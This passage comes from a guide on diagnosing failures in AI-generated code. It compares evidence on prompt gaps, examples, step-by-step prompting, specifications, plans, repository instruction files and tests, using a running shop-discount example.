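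| The completed prompt leads by five or more but passes eight times or fewer | Gap in the prompt and a weakness in the model | Add the information, then go to the repair attempt |
| Both prompts fail most runs, and repeated repairs succeed | Missing check | Add a test that the model didn't write |
| Both prompts fail most runs, and repeated repairs fail | Lack of skill, if the setup is sound | Change the task or the model |
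| Anything else | Undecided | Keep the clearer prompt and the test |

### Filling a gap with an example

The most direct remedy for a gap in the prompt is to state the missing fact. An example input with its correct output can also supply that fact, and it can convey a requirement that the user never thought to put into words.

*Do Advanced Language Models Eliminate the Need for Prompt Engineering* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports an example of this, in which GPT-4o translated Python functions into Java. With a plain request, the translations passed none of the tests, often because the model wrapped the function in a complete class when the tests required the function alone. Adding one example of a finished translation raised the pass rate to 77.6%. From Java into Python, the example made almost no difference (94.7% without it and 94.4% with it).

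The shop owner could add "for $30, $25 and $50, the total is $94.50" to the prompt. The owner should leave the second cart out of the prompt and use it as a test.

### Prompting techniques on newer models

Much older advice on prompting is about technique, such as the common instruction to think step by step (chain-of-thought prompting), rather than about supplying missing facts. Wang and colleagues were among the first to test whether such techniques still helped stronger models. On HumanEval's 164 short problems, chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4o's success rate from 90.4% to 91.5%, or about two problems. The rate for o1-mini, an early model that reasoned before answering, rose from 93.9% to 94.1%.

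*Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) compared older and newer models on 195 Python functions from open-source projects. The table gives the percentage of programs that passed over three runs, calculated from the study's counts. The last column combines examples with correct and deliberately wrong explanations.

| Model | Plain request | Two examples | Step by step | Right and wrong explanations |
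|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41.9 | 46.2 | 41.4 | 45.3 |
| GPT-4o | 42.4 | 43.6 | 41.5 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 36.9 | 34.9 | 35.7 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.3 | 38.1 | 36.8 | 39.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.7 | 38.5 | 38.1 | 36.9 |
| Mistral Large | 40.7 | 45.5 | 39.1 | 45.6 |

Asking for step-by-step reasoning slightly lowered the pass rate of the newer model in each pair. Examples raised it, though GPT-4o gained much less from them than GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Rudyk and colleagues conclude that newer GPT models benefit less from these techniques while Qwen models still benefit substantially. The counts only weakly support the claim about Qwen, since Qwen2.5 gained 0.9 points from two examples and 2.4 points from the explanations. The newer models' results better fit a simpler pattern, where the prompts that helped were the ones that gave extra information about the task.

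These models all date from 2024 or earlier. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* (2025) also reports that telling a model to think step by step, without further guidance, often makes its code worse.

Current models make it difficult to compare answers with and without step-by-step reasoning. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) found in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* that many models write out their reasoning even when told to give only the answer. On competition maths, step-by-step prompting seemed to raise one commercial model's accuracy by 2.7 points. When the researchers cut off its direct answers after a few words, the gain was 16.0 points. Flagship models from three leading developers now reason by default, so telling them to probably adds little.

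Examples can also make answers worse. In the same study, when the prompt included five solved questions that showed only the answers, the models nearly stopped writing out their reasoning, and their accuracy on school maths fell by 5.7 points. The study didn't include coding tasks, but this result is a reason to compare a prompt with and without its examples if the results get worse.

### Written specifications

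In *spec-driven development*, the developer and the agent write a specification, a plan and a task list before the agent writes any code. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built tools for it. Most said that specifications made agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models. After months of use, one team reported on Reddit that they "couldn't prove it improved the code".

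The interviews suggest that a specification can close a gap by showing developers how the agent understood them and what they haven't yet decided. The agent usually wrote the draft, and some developers learned both from reading it. If the draft read "discount each item over $40", the shop owner could correct the rule before any code exists. This works only if the owner reads the draft, and most interviewees who used the tools but hadn't built one read specifications only in part or had other agents review them. Most practitioners skipped specifications for bugs and other small jobs.

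Taghavi and Bhavani (2026), in *Spec Kit Agents*, ran a controlled comparison on 32 new features in five projects. One model wrote the code and another graded it out of 5. Direct coding scored 3.46, and coding from a specification, plan and task list scored 3.51. The score rose to 3.66 when the system also inspected the project before each stage and checked the result afterwards. But in 60 blind votes on six of the features, people preferred the version without these checks 19 times, preferred the version with them 8 times, and called a tie 33 times.

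The small gain from specifications is weak evidence about gaps in a prompt. The system approved every plan automatically, so nobody had a chance to correct a wrong reading. The 32 requests may also have had few gaps.

*The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) says templates don't tell developers whether they have written enough, and offers 40 practices for finding what a specification lacks. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) describes a project in which 31 audits led to fixes for 201 defects before a person ran the program. That count doesn't show how many of the defects direct coding would have produced.

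### Plans agreed before coding

A plan can describe what the program will do, or it can list only the order in which the agent will work. Most experiments test the second kind, which can't supply a missing requirement.

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs of an agent using four different models. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and test the fix. The agent solved more issues with this plan than without one, and repeating the plan every five steps helped further. A poor plan led to worse results than no plan. Adding sensible early stages, such as running the project's existing tests first, could also lower the success rate.

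Results for newer models are less encouraging. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) compared a plain prompt with one that told the agent to plan before coding. With GPT-5.5, planning lowered one measure of success from 28.1% to 24.0% and raised another from 66.8% to 67.3%. GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 showed no consistent gain either.

Planning may matter more for small models. When *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) removed planning from an agent using the 30-billion-parameter Nemotron-3, failures to find the right file rose from 56.3% to 73.8% of all failures. *RigorBench* (2026) reports that enforced planning raised its score by 33% and cut token use by 12%. The score measures how disciplined the agent's process is, including how well it plans, so the gain doesn't show that the code was better.

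### Repository instruction files

Two evaluations from 2026 found no clear improvement in correctness from instruction files such as AGENTS.md, which could be used to fill recurring gaps in prompts.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested four agents on 300 tasks from SWE-bench and 138 new ones from projects whose developers had written files like AGENTS.md. Files generated by a model lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on the first set and 2 points on the second. The developers' own files raised it by 2.4 points. Chance could explain all three differences. Generated files increased the cost by 20% or more because agents read more files and ran more tests. Overviews of the project didn't help agents find the relevant code sooner.

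In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on up to 17 tasks from three Python projects, with three runs per condition.

| Agent | No file | Whole file in every prompt | Files to look up when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

With so few tasks, the experiment would have missed a 30-point effect 43% of the time, so it is weak evidence on its own. Khatri also examined failures that came within a few tests of passing and attributed them to a lack of skill rather than missing knowledge. At least one could instead be due to an incomplete prompt, because Khatri describes its gap as an "exact behavioral specification" and the prompts were pull request descriptions, which often omit what the hidden tests check.

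Gloaguen and colleagues had removed many such omissions. The issues in the smaller projects were often too vague to test, so a model rewrote them as detailed descriptions, which left less missing information for an instruction file to supply. The null result therefore applies mainly to giving general background on tasks that are already well described.

Agents did follow specific instructions in the files. They used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. A line such as "all discounts apply to the order total" is therefore worth including if the shop often changes its discounts, but an overview of the folders probably isn't. Files can also save time. Claude Code ran one project's full test suite less often when the project's file included a warning that the suite took over 20 minutes.

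### Adding the missing check

When the model can write the rule but doesn't notice its mistakes, a test helps more than a longer prompt. Wang and colleagues found this with AgentCoder, a system that writes tests, runs them and sends the failures back to the model. It raised GPT-4o's success rate on HumanEval from 90.4% to 96.3%. Without the feedback and further attempts, the same system scored 87.8%, so the gain came from those rather than from its elaborate prompts.

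The tests have to be right. When translating Python into Java, o1-mini scored 80.3% with a prompt containing one example, but 68.2% with a system that generated its own tests. Wang and colleagues checked those tests by hand and found that some were incomplete or wrong. *Coding Triangle* (2025) reports that models write more accurate tests when they can see a correct human solution, especially for hard problems. Konstantinou found that seeing faulty code makes their tests less accurate.

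Agents that spend more of their steps on validation tend to solve more tasks (correlation 0.50), according to *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), though some strong models do well with little validation. Nearly all the practitioners Agarwal and colleagues interviewed relied mainly on tests that agents had written, and only some also read the code. An agent that misreads a request can write tests that contain the same mistake, so at least one expected result should come from a person.

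Compilers and type checkers are quick to run and check code independently of the model, but they can't find the $100.00 error, because code that discounts single items is valid.

A separate reviewer can find such an error if it is given the intended rule. A second model that only rereads the code is a poor substitute for a test, since the ten models in Cuadron and Gupta's review experiment did little better than guessing. Specific external feedback is more promising. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) planted defects in 25 of 30 pull requests, many of them violations of a project's own rules, and reports that external feedback let cheaper agents repair such violations. The owner can give the reviewer the original request and the two carts, and ask it to show a failing result for every fault it reports.

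### When the model lacks the skill

If a model has the rule and the failing test but still can't write the program, more background won't help, and changing the format of the instructions probably won't either. Tang recommends putting the effort into choosing the model and designing the constraints.

A different model may succeed even if it isn't stronger overall. In Khatri's study, Claude Code solved one task from the Python package manager pdm in four of nine runs, while Codex failed all nine, although Codex did slightly better overall when neither agent had a file. A reasoning model can help with problems that take many steps. In Wang and colleagues' 2024 tests, o1-mini beat GPT-4o by 16.67% on problems that took it five or more steps and by 2.89% on shorter ones. Most leading models now reason by default, so the equivalent today is to raise the reasoning setting or switch to a more capable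 model.

Splitting the task into stages helped FeatureLoop's agents but hurt the models in Laban and colleagues' experiments. It is probably safest to split a program into parts that the owner can specify completely and test separately. For example, one part could add up the cart and another could apply the discount. If only the second fails its test, the owner knows to look for the problem in the discount code.

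For a one-line rule, someone who can program should just write the line. This also works when the diagnosis is undecided.

### The full procedure and the two-minute version

Twenty runs are affordable for one important request. In Gloaguen and colleagues' tests on the smaller projects, a run without an instruction file cost an average of $1.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $0.38 with GPT-5.2, so 20 runs would cost $23 or about $8. Runs for a small discount rule should cost less. Preparing the tests and reading the session record will usually take more effort than the runs.

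The full procedure is worth the effort when the same failure keeps happening, when a team is choosing a model or deciding how to write its requests, or when another wrong program could do real damage. For a single script, getting a working program is enough.

The two-minute version keeps the parts that lead most quickly to a fix.

1. Work out one correct result by hand, on an input where the possible readings differ.
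2. Look for the words in the prompt that require this result. If they are missing, add the rule and run the completed prompt in a new conversation. If they are there, show the model the failing case.
3. Test the new program on a second input that the model hasn't seen.
4. If it fails again, try another model or write that part yourself.

If the new program passes, the owner has a working discount but can only guess why it passed. The information added to the prompt may have fixed the problem, or the second run may have gone better by chance.
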